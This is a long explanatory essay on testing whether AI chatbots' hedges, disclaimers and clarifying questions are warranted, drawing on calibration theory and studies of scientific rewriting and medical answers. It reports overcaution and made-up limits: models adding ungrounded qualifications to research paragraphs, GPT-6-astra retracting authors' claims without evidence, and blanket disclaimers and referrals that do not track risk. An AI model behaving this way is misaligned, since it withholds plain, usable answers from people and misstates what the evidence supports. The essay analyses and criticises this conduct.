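With 20 euros at stake, the sparing chatbot's hedges are worth more than the cautious one's, because the traveller wastes no effort on right answers. With 80 euros at stake, the sparing chatbot's hedges are worth nothing, because its plain answers are wrong too often to trust. According to Blackwell's 1953 paper, when there are only two states, such as right and wrong, the comparison depends on two kinds of error. A hedge can cast doubt on a right answer, or be missing from a wrong one. The sparing chatbot never doubts a right answer and the cautious one never fails to doubt a wrong one, so neither is a garbled version of the other.

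A single discrimination score does not show this. On the first test's measure, the cautious chatbot scores 0.82 and the sparing one 0.70, so a tester would prefer the cautious one, even though a traveller who stands to lose 20 euros should prefer the sparing one.

### From readers' forecasts to readers' actions

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and co-authors applied this kind of reasoning to the wording of AI answers. They proposed judging a text by the forecasts its readers can make from it. A reader sees a passage written by the model, then gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The text is linguistically calibrated if these forecasts are calibrated.

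The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to write passages containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score, to reward passages that led a simulated reader to make good forecasts. The resulting passages supported better-calibrated forecasts than passages from models trained only to be factual, at comparable accuracy.

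The proposal shifted attention from the model's confidence to what a reader can do with the text, but it covers only the reader's forecast. A reader who correctly puts the chance of error at 21% still has to know whether that is high enough to justify checking. Later work adds the payoffs. Guo and colleagues measure information by how much it could improve an ideal decision-maker's result, for instance when getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50. Two frameworks from 2026 use the payoffs to determine what an AI should do when it is unclear what the user wants.

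### Whether to ask or act

When a traveller asks about the last train without saying which of two stations they are leaving from, the chatbot can ask or guess. Suppose 60% of travellers mean the central station and 40% the harbour, and each station has its own last train. If the chatbot assumes the central station and a wrong guess makes the traveller miss an 80-euro train, guessing costs 32 euros on average. Asking is clearly better if the question takes 0.50 euros' worth of attention. But if the traveller would notice "from the central station" in the answer and reply "I meant the harbour", a wrong guess only adds one message, so answering first is better, and giving both times may be better still.

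Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, published a general method for this choice in January 2026. The AI repeats four steps:

1. List what the user might want, and estimate the probability of each possibility.
2. For each question it could ask, imagine the possible replies and re-estimate the probabilities after each one.
3. Calculate how much better the best action would be, on average, after the reply than now, and subtract the cost of asking.
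4. Ask the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise act.

The usual alternative is a confidence threshold, where the AI keeps asking until it is, say, 90% sure. In one example, this threshold made the AI ask too many questions in an animal guessing game and too few when diagnosing a patient. The reward was 1 for identifying the animal and 10 for the correct diagnosis, minus 0.05 for each question. In the animal game, the new method stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold method needed 17 questions to reach 90% and gave the same answer. In the medical case, the threshold method reached 90% after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The new method continued to the thirteenth question and correctly diagnosed constipation.

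Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on these tasks, on choosing flights and on online shopping. They report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the flight task with GPT-4.1, it asked 1.5 questions on average and did as well as a method that always asked four. For Gemini on the combined animal and medical task, they varied the cost of a question:

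| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

The comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the best setting of the alternatives separately for each cost. Still, the method lost at the two highest costs, and at 0.20 the winner asked no questions. An AI with accurate estimates would have seen that its questions weren't worth their cost and done at least as well on average, so these losses point to faulty estimates. Dong and colleagues did find the models' stated probabilities less reliable for diagnosis than for animals. With GPT-4.1 and low-cost questions, asking as many as the rules allowed also beat the method slightly, 14.40 to 14.14.

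*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) added the possibility that the user corrects a wrong answer. Its system, REVOIR, compares the value of asking with the value of acting now and perhaps hearing a correction. On ambiguous factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B, allowing corrections raised the total number of questions and corrections for most methods. It lowered the total for REVOIR, because REVOIR sometimes answered first and relied on the user to object.

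Another version tries only to reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants. When the first answer was final, this version asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54 on a correctness scale from 0 to 1, while REVOIR reached 0.55 with 5.6 questions. When users could make corrections, the uncertainty-reducing version scored slightly higher than REVOIR, 0.58 against 0.57, but needed 6.9 questions and corrections instead of 3.6. Most of what it learned about the user's meaning evidently did little to improve the answer.

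REVOIR also planned household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specially to ask them, which satisfied 44%. It also did about six points better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make the trade-off well. When GPT-5.4 mini had more time to reason about the factual questions, it asked for very few clarifications and seems to have used the time to improve its answer to a question it might have misunderstood.

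Both studies used language models or prepared data in place of real users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated users with people, who made the same decision about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Real users may tire of questions sooner or fail to notice that an answer needs correcting.

Neither framework treats a hedge as a separate option, but the same arithmetic applies. A hedge is worth adding if the average loss it prevents when the model uses it exceeds the cost of reading it. The train hedge easily meets this condition with 80 euros at stake. If reading it costs 0.05 euros and it appears in a fifth of the answers, the average reading cost is 0.01 euros per question, compared with a benefit of 0.96 euros.

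### When the model doesn't know the stakes

The calculation needs a figure that a chatbot seldom has. Dong and colleagues told their AI how much a right diagnosis was worth and what each question cost. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set how many words they were willing to read and write. But someone who asks about the last train usually doesn't say how bad it would be to miss it.

This problem is serious when a model decides for the reader whether a doubt matters, and less serious when it reports the doubt in a usable form. "22:40, but about one in five of my times for this line are wrong" is useful whatever the stakes, because readers can weigh the error rate against the harm a wrong time would do them. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec advises mentioning a doubt that would or should change what the user does, but the model still has to predict what the user might do. If that prediction could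 go either way and the stakes might be high, including an unnecessary hedge is usually less harmful than omitting a necessary one.

Blackwell's theorem helps developers more than it helps the model in a single conversation, because developers can safely adopt a change that makes hedges more informative in Blackwell's sense even if they don't know anyone's stakes. When payoffs are unknown, Guo and colleagues propose comparing signals under all proper scoring rules, which grade forecasts so that people get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities. A signal that scores best under every such rule is the better choice whatever the stakes. When the best signal depends on the rule, as with the sparing and cautious chatbots, someone has to decide which readers to favour.

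### When one answer serves many readers

A published answer or a standard reply may reach all three kinds of reader, those with 5, 80 and 250 euros at stake. If they are equally common, the train hedge is worth 0.96 euros to one kind and nothing to the other two, or 0.32 euros on average. That is still far more than the time spent reading it is worth.

A caveat can also be worth including on average when it matters to very few readers. Suppose one reader in 1,000 takes a blood thinner that reacts badly with a recommended supplement, and would pay 10,000 euros to avoid the harm that a warning would prevent. The warning is worth an average of 10 euros per reader, although 999 in 1,000 gain nothing from it. Starting it with "If you take blood thinners" lets most of those 999 skip the rest.

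This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone defending an empty hedge can imagine a reader who might need it. A tester can ask the defender who would act differently, what they would do, and what loss that would prevent. Someone defending "Consult a professional before making any decision" in an answer about a recipe or a film can rarely answer these questions well. B's warning about schedules also fails if it is a blanket hedge, however much the reader stands to lose.

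### Doubts that change no decision

If someone asks a chatbot who designed a lighthouse just out of curiosity, the "probably" in "Probably Thomas Reeve" won't affect what they do, so on a strict reading it fails the third test. But leaving it out would mislead them about how good the evidence is.

Statisticians have long recognised that people want information for more than making decisions. In 1956 D. V. Lindley proposed a measure of information for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that Lindley's measure fits into their framework: if the reward is the accuracy of a belief instead of the success of an action, the value of a question is the amount of uncertainty it is expected to remove. Blackwell's ranking also applies to the accuracy of beliefs. Pruss (2025) explains that one experiment is at least as good as another by this standard, under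 every proper scoring rule, exactly when it satisfies a condition that goes back to Blackwell's 1953 paper.

The timetable hedge therefore has a measurable value for a reader who only wants to know how far to believe the answers. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. A reader who knows that 5% of the answers are wrong has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether each one is right before seeing its wording. Knowing whether an answer is hedged reduces this to an average of 0.21 bits, while a blanket hedge does not reduce it at all. The reduction from the timetable hedge is the same whether a missed train would cost 5 euros or 250.

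The objection is right about the strict reading, so the test should also count a more accurate belief as a benefit when the reader wants one. Defensive vagueness still fails, because it improves neither the reader's actions nor their beliefs. The honest "probably" about the lighthouse's designer passes, provided that the evidence for that claim really is weaker. For a reader who asked only about opening hours, the same hedge is accurate but irrelevant, and the best answer leaves out the designer altogether.

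## Fourth test: would the hedge disappear if the doubt did?

The "probably" in "Probably Thomas Reeve" is honest only if the evidence for Reeve really is weak, and the wording can't show that. A chatbot may have added the word because two sources disagree, or because the user mentioned that a historian would check the answer. The contrast test separates these explanations by changing one thing at a time, the evidence or the request, to see which of them the hedge responds to. It has two halves:

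- Keep the request and remove the doubt. The hedge should go.
- Keep the evidence and change only the request or the threat of criticism. The hedge should stay as it was.

### One change at a time

The editor who pasted in the new timetable to check answer C was removing the doubt. Suppose the editor now asks three chatbots for the last train on the Sunday before Christmas. Each receives either the old timetable, which expires on 14 December, or the new one. Half of the requests also end with "A colleague marks these answers and is very strict." The editor runs each version in 20 fresh chats and counts the replies that contain a hedge:

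| Timetable | Strict colleague | Chatbot that follows the evidence | Chatbot that follows the threat | Chatbot that hedges everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | 18 | 4 | 20 |
| New | No | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Old | Yes | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| New | Yes | 1 | 18 | 20 |

The chatbot whose hedges depend on the evidence passes both halves of the test. The one whose hedges depend on the threat fails both, because its hedges hardly change with the new timetable and change a great deal with the strict colleague. The one that hedges everything never changes its hedges, so an editor who varied only the request would think it sound. The editor would need the new timetable to detect the problem. A difference as small as that between 18 and 17 is well within chance.

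The change to the request also has to avoid giving the chatbot a good new reason to hedge. "I have a flight to catch" makes an error more serious, so the chatbot may rightly add a warning it would otherwise leave out. "Check this carefully" may lead it to find a real gap in the timetable. Mentioning the strict colleague changes neither the evidence nor what the traveller stands to lose, so the result is easier to interpret.

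### Questions with a missing detail

Hedging should rise and fall with doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without the detail that identifies the subject. For instance, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The expected answer stayed the same.

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases. They answered the rest, and the error rate for answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The published figures imply that the share of answers with a hedge also rose, from about 14% to 22%. That is an improvement, but most answers to incomplete questions still had no hedge.

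The extra hedges also fell largely on right answers. The share of right answers with a hedge doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%, while the share of wrong answers with one rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption. With the four words "Assuming you mean Geronimo", the user would have known exactly what to check.

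### Nine requests for the same paragraph

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that covers the other half of the test. The researchers gave language models paragraphs from research papers and varied the task. They call a change defensive if it narrows or questions a claim without support in the material the model received. The experiment was designed to tell whether such changes correct claims that went too far or forestall a reviewer's criticism.

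The 77 paragraphs came from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers. All 20 first appeared online before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so no chatbot helped write them. The paragraphs explained what was new, listed contributions, analysed results or discussed implications. The 12 models were eight versions of GPT, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, and four models from other developers. Each model received one paragraph and a phrase identifying its place in the paper.

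A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared every sentence with the original paragraph and gave it one of seven labels. Three of the labels count as ungrounded qualifications:

- Not-shown statement: the sentence denies that the results establish something, or tells readers how to interpret them.
- Ungrounded doubt: it raises a limitation, a rival explanation or a missing check that the original doesn't mention.
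- Generic scope: it restricts a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them.

Limitations that the original itself states have their own label and don't count. The remaining labels cover future work, claims and everything else.

To check the coder, the researchers had another model plant 441 sentences of known type in the authors' paragraphs. The coder caught 300 of the 308 planted ungrounded qualifications (97%) and wrongly flagged 8 of the 133 planted claims and genuine limitations (6%). Planted sentences are probably easier to recognise than natural ones. On the actual rewrites, a second model agreed with the coder only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.66). Both still found the most ungrounded qualifications in GPT-6-astra's text.

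The authors' originals contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. The rewrites contained these:

| Model | Asked only to polish | Asked to make it hold up under peer review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 |
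| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

No model added qualifications when it only polished the text. When the request mentioned peer review, GPT-6-astra added them to almost every paragraph that analysed results. It also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, meaning that its rewrite explicitly denied them as originally written. No other model retracted more than 1%.

Liao and colleagues next tried nine requests on a smaller group of models. These are the results for GPT-6-astra, where "softened" means that the rewrite made a claim more tentative or confined it to the tested settings:

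| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish it | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a leading conference | 11% | 0.0% |
| Maximise its chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it hold up under notoriously harsh review | 33% | 5.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
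| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

The paragraphs were the same throughout, so the evidence can't explain the differences. GPT-6-astra's caution clearly fails this half of the contrast test.

High stakes alone don't explain the retractions. Authors who ask for a better chance of acceptance at a conference have as much at stake as those who ask for a reply to reviewers, but the request about acceptance produced far fewer retractions. Naming a reviewer's concerns also led to the most added qualifications, and even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some in response.

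But models also add qualifications when the prompt doesn't mention a reviewer. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many as it did for peer review, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added about as many as they did for peer review. Models also added them when writing new paragraphs from a sheet of facts about each paper, with no mention of review. There, GPT-6-astra put at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph. The common factor seems to be that the model has to judge what the evidence supports, which polishing doesn't require.

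The researchers also had models criticise a paragraph and then revise it to address their own criticism. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 11% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6-sol 18%, GPT-6-astra 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 1.2%. In one case, the authors had written that a network "has better stability properties", and the model changed this to say that they made no such claim, although its own review was the only new material it had. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length, whereas three rounds of polishing left the authors' claims almost unchanged.

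### Why a triggered hedge can still be correct

A model asked only to polish a paragraph has no reason to question its claims, so if the paragraph overstates a result, the polished version will too. Asking the model to check the claims may then bring out a doubt that was justified all along. Even when a hedge appears only because someone asked for a check, we need to look at the evidence to tell whether it is right.

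Liao and colleagues therefore had two PhD students compare GPT-6-astra's rewrites with the full papers. They used the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and the students didn't know which model or request had produced them. The sample contained 58 claims, 46 of which the automatic tracker had marked as retracted. Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed about the status of 39 of these:

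| The authors' claim, according to both students | Claims changed | Verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated, or contradicted by the results | 20 | All 20 warranted |
| An explanation that the results neither confirm nor refute | 15 | 6 warranted, 4 unnecessary, no shared verdict of either kind on 5 |
| Supported | 4 | All 4 unnecessary |

Both students classified 18 of the changes as retractions. They judged 13 of those warranted and one unnecessary, and none of the 18 concerned a claim that both found supported.

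One warranted retraction involved a method for finding which words a language model relies on. The method did well on datasets of short sentences, which the authors attributed to such data being simpler to interpret. GPT-6-astra objected that the comparison didn't separate sentence length from other differences between the datasets. The full paper doesn't separate them either, so the objection is correct.

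One unnecessary change involved summaries of scientific articles for lay readers. The paper says that summaries from the journal eLife simplify more, and readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirm it. GPT-6-astra had seen only one paragraph, without those scores, and wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". Its doubt was reasonable given what it had seen, but unnecessary for a reader with the whole paper.

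The added qualifications did worse than the retractions. The students judged 60 of them, 36 from GPT-6-astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong, and they disagreed on the other 5. A redundant qualification is true but tells a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim. The 36 redundant qualifications fit the definition of defensive vagueness, but the 16 warranted ones do not, even though the coder had found no support for them in the paragraph.

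A tester should therefore check a hedge that changes with the request rather than delete it. The same result makes missing hedges harder to interpret. That a model didn't mention the sentence-length problem while polishing was no evidence that the explanation was sound, so authors can't take a polished paragraph without hedges as approval of their claims.

The tracker had marked most of the sampled claims as retracted, so the check can't show how many overstated claims GPT-6-astra left unretracted. The students agreed on only 18 retractions, while the tracker had counted 46, which suggests that the retraction rates in the tables are too high. An automated check also failed. A language model judged claims against a summary of each paper's evidence, but two other students rejected all 12 of its verdicts that a claim was overstated or contradicted.

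### AI reviewers and human readers

Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also reviewed the paragraphs and scored them from 1 to 10. The versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns received overall scores 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than the polished ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPT-6-astra's cautious versions drew more complaints about excessive caution, but even in the reviews with that complaint, they scored higher on average than its polished versions.

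To isolate the effect of the qualifications, the researchers had Grok 4.7 remove only those from 144 rewrites. The overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. Some of the drop may reflect lost content, because the overall score fell by 0.41 points where the cuts were smallest and 1.24 where they were largest. Even so, the AI reviewers rewarded wording that was mostly redundant in the sample the students checked. An author who revises with one AI system to please another could end up with more redundant qualifications.

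Four senior PhD students in computer science read 20 of GPT-6-astra's paragraphs, each in either the polished or the cautious version. On seven-point scales, they rated the cautious versions as less easy to read (5.05 against 5.75) and as taking more effort to understand (3.60 against 2.55). The authors also seemed less certain in the cautious versions (3.38 against 4.35 on a five-point scale). The readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to reveal any loss of understanding. Four people are too few to represent readers in general, and nobody has tested the other models' rewrites this way.

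The results concern English computer science papers, and each model wrote only one version per request. The later GPT versions ran with high reasoning effort and GPT-4o did not, so part of the rise across versions may come from that setting. Liao and colleagues also didn't repeat the rewrites with the full paper supplied, so their results don't show whether the redundant qualifications disappear when the model has the evidence that makes them unnecessary.

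### Health questions with and without doubt

Testers need cases where someone has already established whether there is doubt. HealthBench, OpenAI's test for medical answers, provides some. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). One of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as expressing doubt appropriately when the clinical situation is ambiguous or the evidence is weak.

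*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes how physicians sorted a set of the conversations by the kind of doubt involved. Some contain doubt that more information would resolve, some contain only doubt that medicine can't yet resolve, and some contain none. A parent who asks for a dose without giving the child's weight would belong with the resolvable cases. A chatbot whose hedges follow the evidence should ask for the weight in that case, explain the state of the research when the science is unsettled, and answer plainly when there is no doubt. Advice to consult a doctor is a blanket hedge if the chatbot gives it to all three users alike.

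This comparison is looser than the one with the timetables because the conversations differ in more than how much doubt they involve. A tester can tighten it by adding the child's weight to the parent's question and asking again.

The physicians' own judgments are also less dependable for some cases than for others. Borgohain and Mariathas looked at how often they disagreed about whether an answer met a given criterion:

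| Kind of doubt in the conversation | Judgments on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| More information could resolve at least some of it | 28.0% |
| Medicine can't yet resolve it | 13.4% |
| None | 13.2% |

The physicians didn't disagree any more when the medicine was unsettled than when it was settled. They disagreed twice as much when a question lacked information, perhaps because each physician filled the gap differently. A low score for hedging on such a question may therefore reflect who graded it, although the kind of doubt explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

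### Users who demand a straight answer

Users can push a model towards certainty as well as towards caution. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which describes a way of training medical models against lists of criteria, includes a case where a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. The original model says that the tea works as well as antidepressants and loses 10 points. After training, the model refuses to be definitive, describes the limited evidence in favour and recommends involving a clinician. The evidence is equally thin however the user phrases the question, so the model should keep this hedge even when the user demands certainty.

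*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a forum post by a high-school student, measured how often such demands succeed. It tested three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 questions, half factual and half matters of opinion. Each question came in three versions: one that invited caveats, one with no added instruction, and one that demanded a straight answer with "No maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o-mini scored the 900 answers from 0 for no hedging to 4 for avoiding any commitment.

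| Question | Caveats invited | No addition | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

A human rater gave the same score in 67% of a sample of 100 answers and a score within one point in 92%, so the large differences are probably real. Their meaning is less clear, because the gentle version asks for caveats and the forceful one forbids them, and the models may simply have followed instructions. A hedge that a model drops when told to could have been empty or the most useful part of the answer.

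In one example, a model gently asked for the boiling point of water at sea level added that it changes with atmospheric pressure, although "at sea level" already largely fixes the pressure. All three models also hedged heavily when gently asked how many continents there are, but that uncertainty is real because schools in different countries teach different numbers.

When told to give a straight answer about whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then explained that it had removed the qualifiers on request and that the result was misleading. None of the other 899 answers included such a warning. The experiment measured style, not accuracy, so it can't show how many of the other lost hedges mattered.

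Changing the prompt can add or remove medical cautions just as easily. In answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels, *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* (2025) found cautionary statements in about 70% of GPT-4o's answers under one style of prompt and in 1.3% under another. Supplying better evidence is therefore a better way for a user to test whether a chatbot's doubt is real than asking in a firmer tone.

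### Fewer disclaimers, plenty of referrals

"I am not a doctor" is true of a chatbot whatever the user asks, so it fails the contrast test as a hedge on a particular answer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted such statements in answers to 500 medical questions based on patients' internet searches. The share of answers containing one fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

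The disclaimers had never been a good guide to risk. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, disclaimed 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, although it was neither a psychiatrist nor a pharmacist. In readings of medical images, disclaimers did reflect how serious the finding might be. GPT-4 Turbo added one to 34% of its answers about mammograms, but to 52% when the image looked most suspicious for cancer. The seriousness of a finding is useful to know, but it isn't the same as how likely the answer is to be wrong.

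In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) examined whether disclaimers were linked to potentially harmful answers. They described ten eye problems to both chatbots, five times each. DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were about as common on problems with few potentially harmful answers as on those with many. ChatGPT-4o's were slightly less common on problems with more such answers. All five of its answers about a scratched cornea were potentially harmful, and none had a disclaimer. Ten problems are too few to establish a trend, but a patient couldn't have used the disclaimers to spot the potentially harmful answers.

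Chatbots can give fewer disclaimers and still urge caution. Sharma and colleagues left out advice to see a doctor because it doesn't describe the model's own limits. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) included it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* and found that 97% of 908 answers from four chatbots advised the patient to consult a professional.

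At that rate, readers can learn little from "see a doctor" about whether a case needs one. Urgent advice, such as "go to the emergency department," is much more informative. A doctor and a psychologist had rated 34% of the patients' questions as suitable for self-care or a later appointment, but only 15 (7%) of the 213 answers that told the patient to seek help urgently were about these questions.

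Disclaimer counts vary so much with the definition and the task that a single trend may mislead. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8% of newer models' text answers about back pain but 28% of their answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays.

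Claiming to be an expert doesn't remove such warnings. *Wrong with Confidence* tested 50 harmless safety questions, such as why people should never mix bleach and ammonia. Safety caveats appeared in 90.8% of answers to anonymous users, 94.4% to self-described physicians and 89.6% to self-described pharmacology researchers. The rate rose to 99.2% for users who said they were patients with a new prescription, perhaps because a new medicine is itself a reason for caution. These rates look like near-blanket caution, though the experiment didn't include questions where a caveat would have been out of place.

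### Would one notice do the same job?

A standing disclaimer may still be worth having for reasons other than the reliability of a particular answer, such as legal liability. Reis and colleagues say it is unresolved whether developers, institutions or users are liable for harm from AI medical advice, and warn that inconsistent disclaimers may expose both developers and users to claims. Where a law requires a warning with every answer, the developer has to include it even if it tells the reader little, but can set it apart from the answer so that readers don't mistake it for doubt about a specific dose or diagnosis.

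The other reason is that many readers are new to AI. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) found that people tend to view AI positively but know little about it and have vague ideas of how the technology works. Someone who assumes that a chatbot looks up every answer in a medical database learns something important from a first warning. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer for this reason, but they also want them to vary with the severity of the case, the potential for harm and the risk of misunderstanding. Such a warning would tell experienced users something too, because it would no longer be a blanket hedge.

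Both arguments assume that disclaimers have an effect, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on notices shown with AI-written scientific texts. The type of notice didn't change how readers judged the texts and barely changed how they saw the author. In the third experiment, a basic notice had no more effect than no notice, but notices about AI's strengths and notices about its limitations both raised credibility, so a warning about limitations can evidently make a text seem more trustworthy. But Reis and colleagues cite an earlier study of voice assistants and similar tools in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

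None of these experiments compared one notice in the interface with a disclaimer in every answer. Repeating a fact that never changes, such as the chatbot's lack of a medical licence, probably adds as little as repeating an overall error rate, and it has the same drawbacks as any blanket hedge.

A single notice can fail when the answer leaves the interface. A daughter who forwards a chatbot's advice to her father sends the text without the notice at the bottom of the screen, and a company that builds the model into its own app may never display the notice. Sharma and colleagues collected the chatbots' answers through the developers' programming interfaces, so their figures can't show what notices ordinary users saw on the websites. A label included in copied text would reach the father, and a contract could require the company to show the notice.

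With those exceptions, a notice that users see before their first medical question would probably work as well as a disclaimer under every answer. The notice could include "I am not a doctor" and the overall error rate, if the developer knows it. "You haven't said whether you take blood thinners" still has to appear in the answer, and should disappear once the user has answered.

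## Checking how readers understand and use the hedge

A hedge can pass all four tests and still fail if the reader misreads or overlooks it. Suppose a chatbot marks its doubtful train times with "probably", says its timetable has expired, and drops the hedge once it has the new one. A traveller who takes "probably" to mean "almost certainly", or skips the hedge, can miss the train. The four tests apply only to the answers, so finding such failures takes experiments with readers.

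### How likely is "likely"?

Psychologists have long asked people to translate phrases such as "likely" into percentages. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 articles from 1967 to 2018 and calculated an average for each of 35 phrases. These are four of them:

| Phrase | Average reading | 95% margin for the average |
|---|---|---|
| "impossible" | 7% | 0–14% |
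| "perhaps" | 50% | 43–57% |
| "reasonably possible" | 62% | 58–66% |
| "definite" | 95% | 90–99% |

The margins show how precisely the studies estimate the average reading, but individual readings vary far more. In one study that Vogel and colleagues cite, people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 95%.

That range is wide enough to change what people do. A traveller with 20 euros at stake should check when the chance of error is above 10%. One traveller reads "The last train is likely to be at 22:40" as a 5% chance of error and rightly doesn't check, while another reads it as a 50% chance and rightly does.

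People agree more on how to rank probability phrases than on what numbers they stand for. In one study, British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases similarly but gave them quite different numbers. Readers can therefore use "likely" and "very likely" to decide which claim to check first, but the words are a poor guide to whether a claim needs checking.

The averages may not apply well to chatbot users. For 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain. About half of the studies presented the phrases without context, and only one asked patients.

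Ratings of AI-written hedges vary a great deal too. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 confidence ratings, five for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. They kept only ratings close to the average given by workers who had reliably followed the instructions. That left 12,762 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had three or more. Carelessness explains some of the loss, since some workers gave 100 to a refusal to answer. But the filter also removes ratings from readers who honestly understood a hedge differently, so a decisiveness score based on the remaining ratings describes a typical reader but not how much readers differ.

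*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) turns the averages into rules for models. Based on the results of Vogel and colleagues, it assigns "unlikely" to confidence between 20% and 30%, "likely" to 55–70% and "very likely" to 80–90%. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one of the trained models replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director. The word may match the model's confidence, but a reader could take the sentence as a denial and wonder why it mentions Elsley. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would answer the question and express the same doubt.

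### Would a number be clearer?

A number removes disagreement about how strong a word is, if readers see it. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), which reports an experiment on the wording of US intelligence reports, notes that readers often ignore numerical guidelines printed alongside a text. In 2009 David Budescu and co-authors tested sentences from climate reports and found that readers agreed better on the meaning when the sentence included the number, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]", than when they had to look it up in a table.

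Readers may still disagree about what the number measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with labels such as "85%" under an answer. Most preferred percentages to "high" or "low" confidence because they seemed more exact. But the participants understood the figure in several ways:

- the probability that the answer is right
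- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the AI has already checked its work.

Several people switched between meanings during a single interview. The differences matter because someone who thinks the AI has already checked the answer has little reason to check it again, while someone who sees a 15% chance of error may have good reason to.

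Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Nearly 95% said they checked answers sometimes but not always. They mostly looked for more information online or reviewed the AI's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

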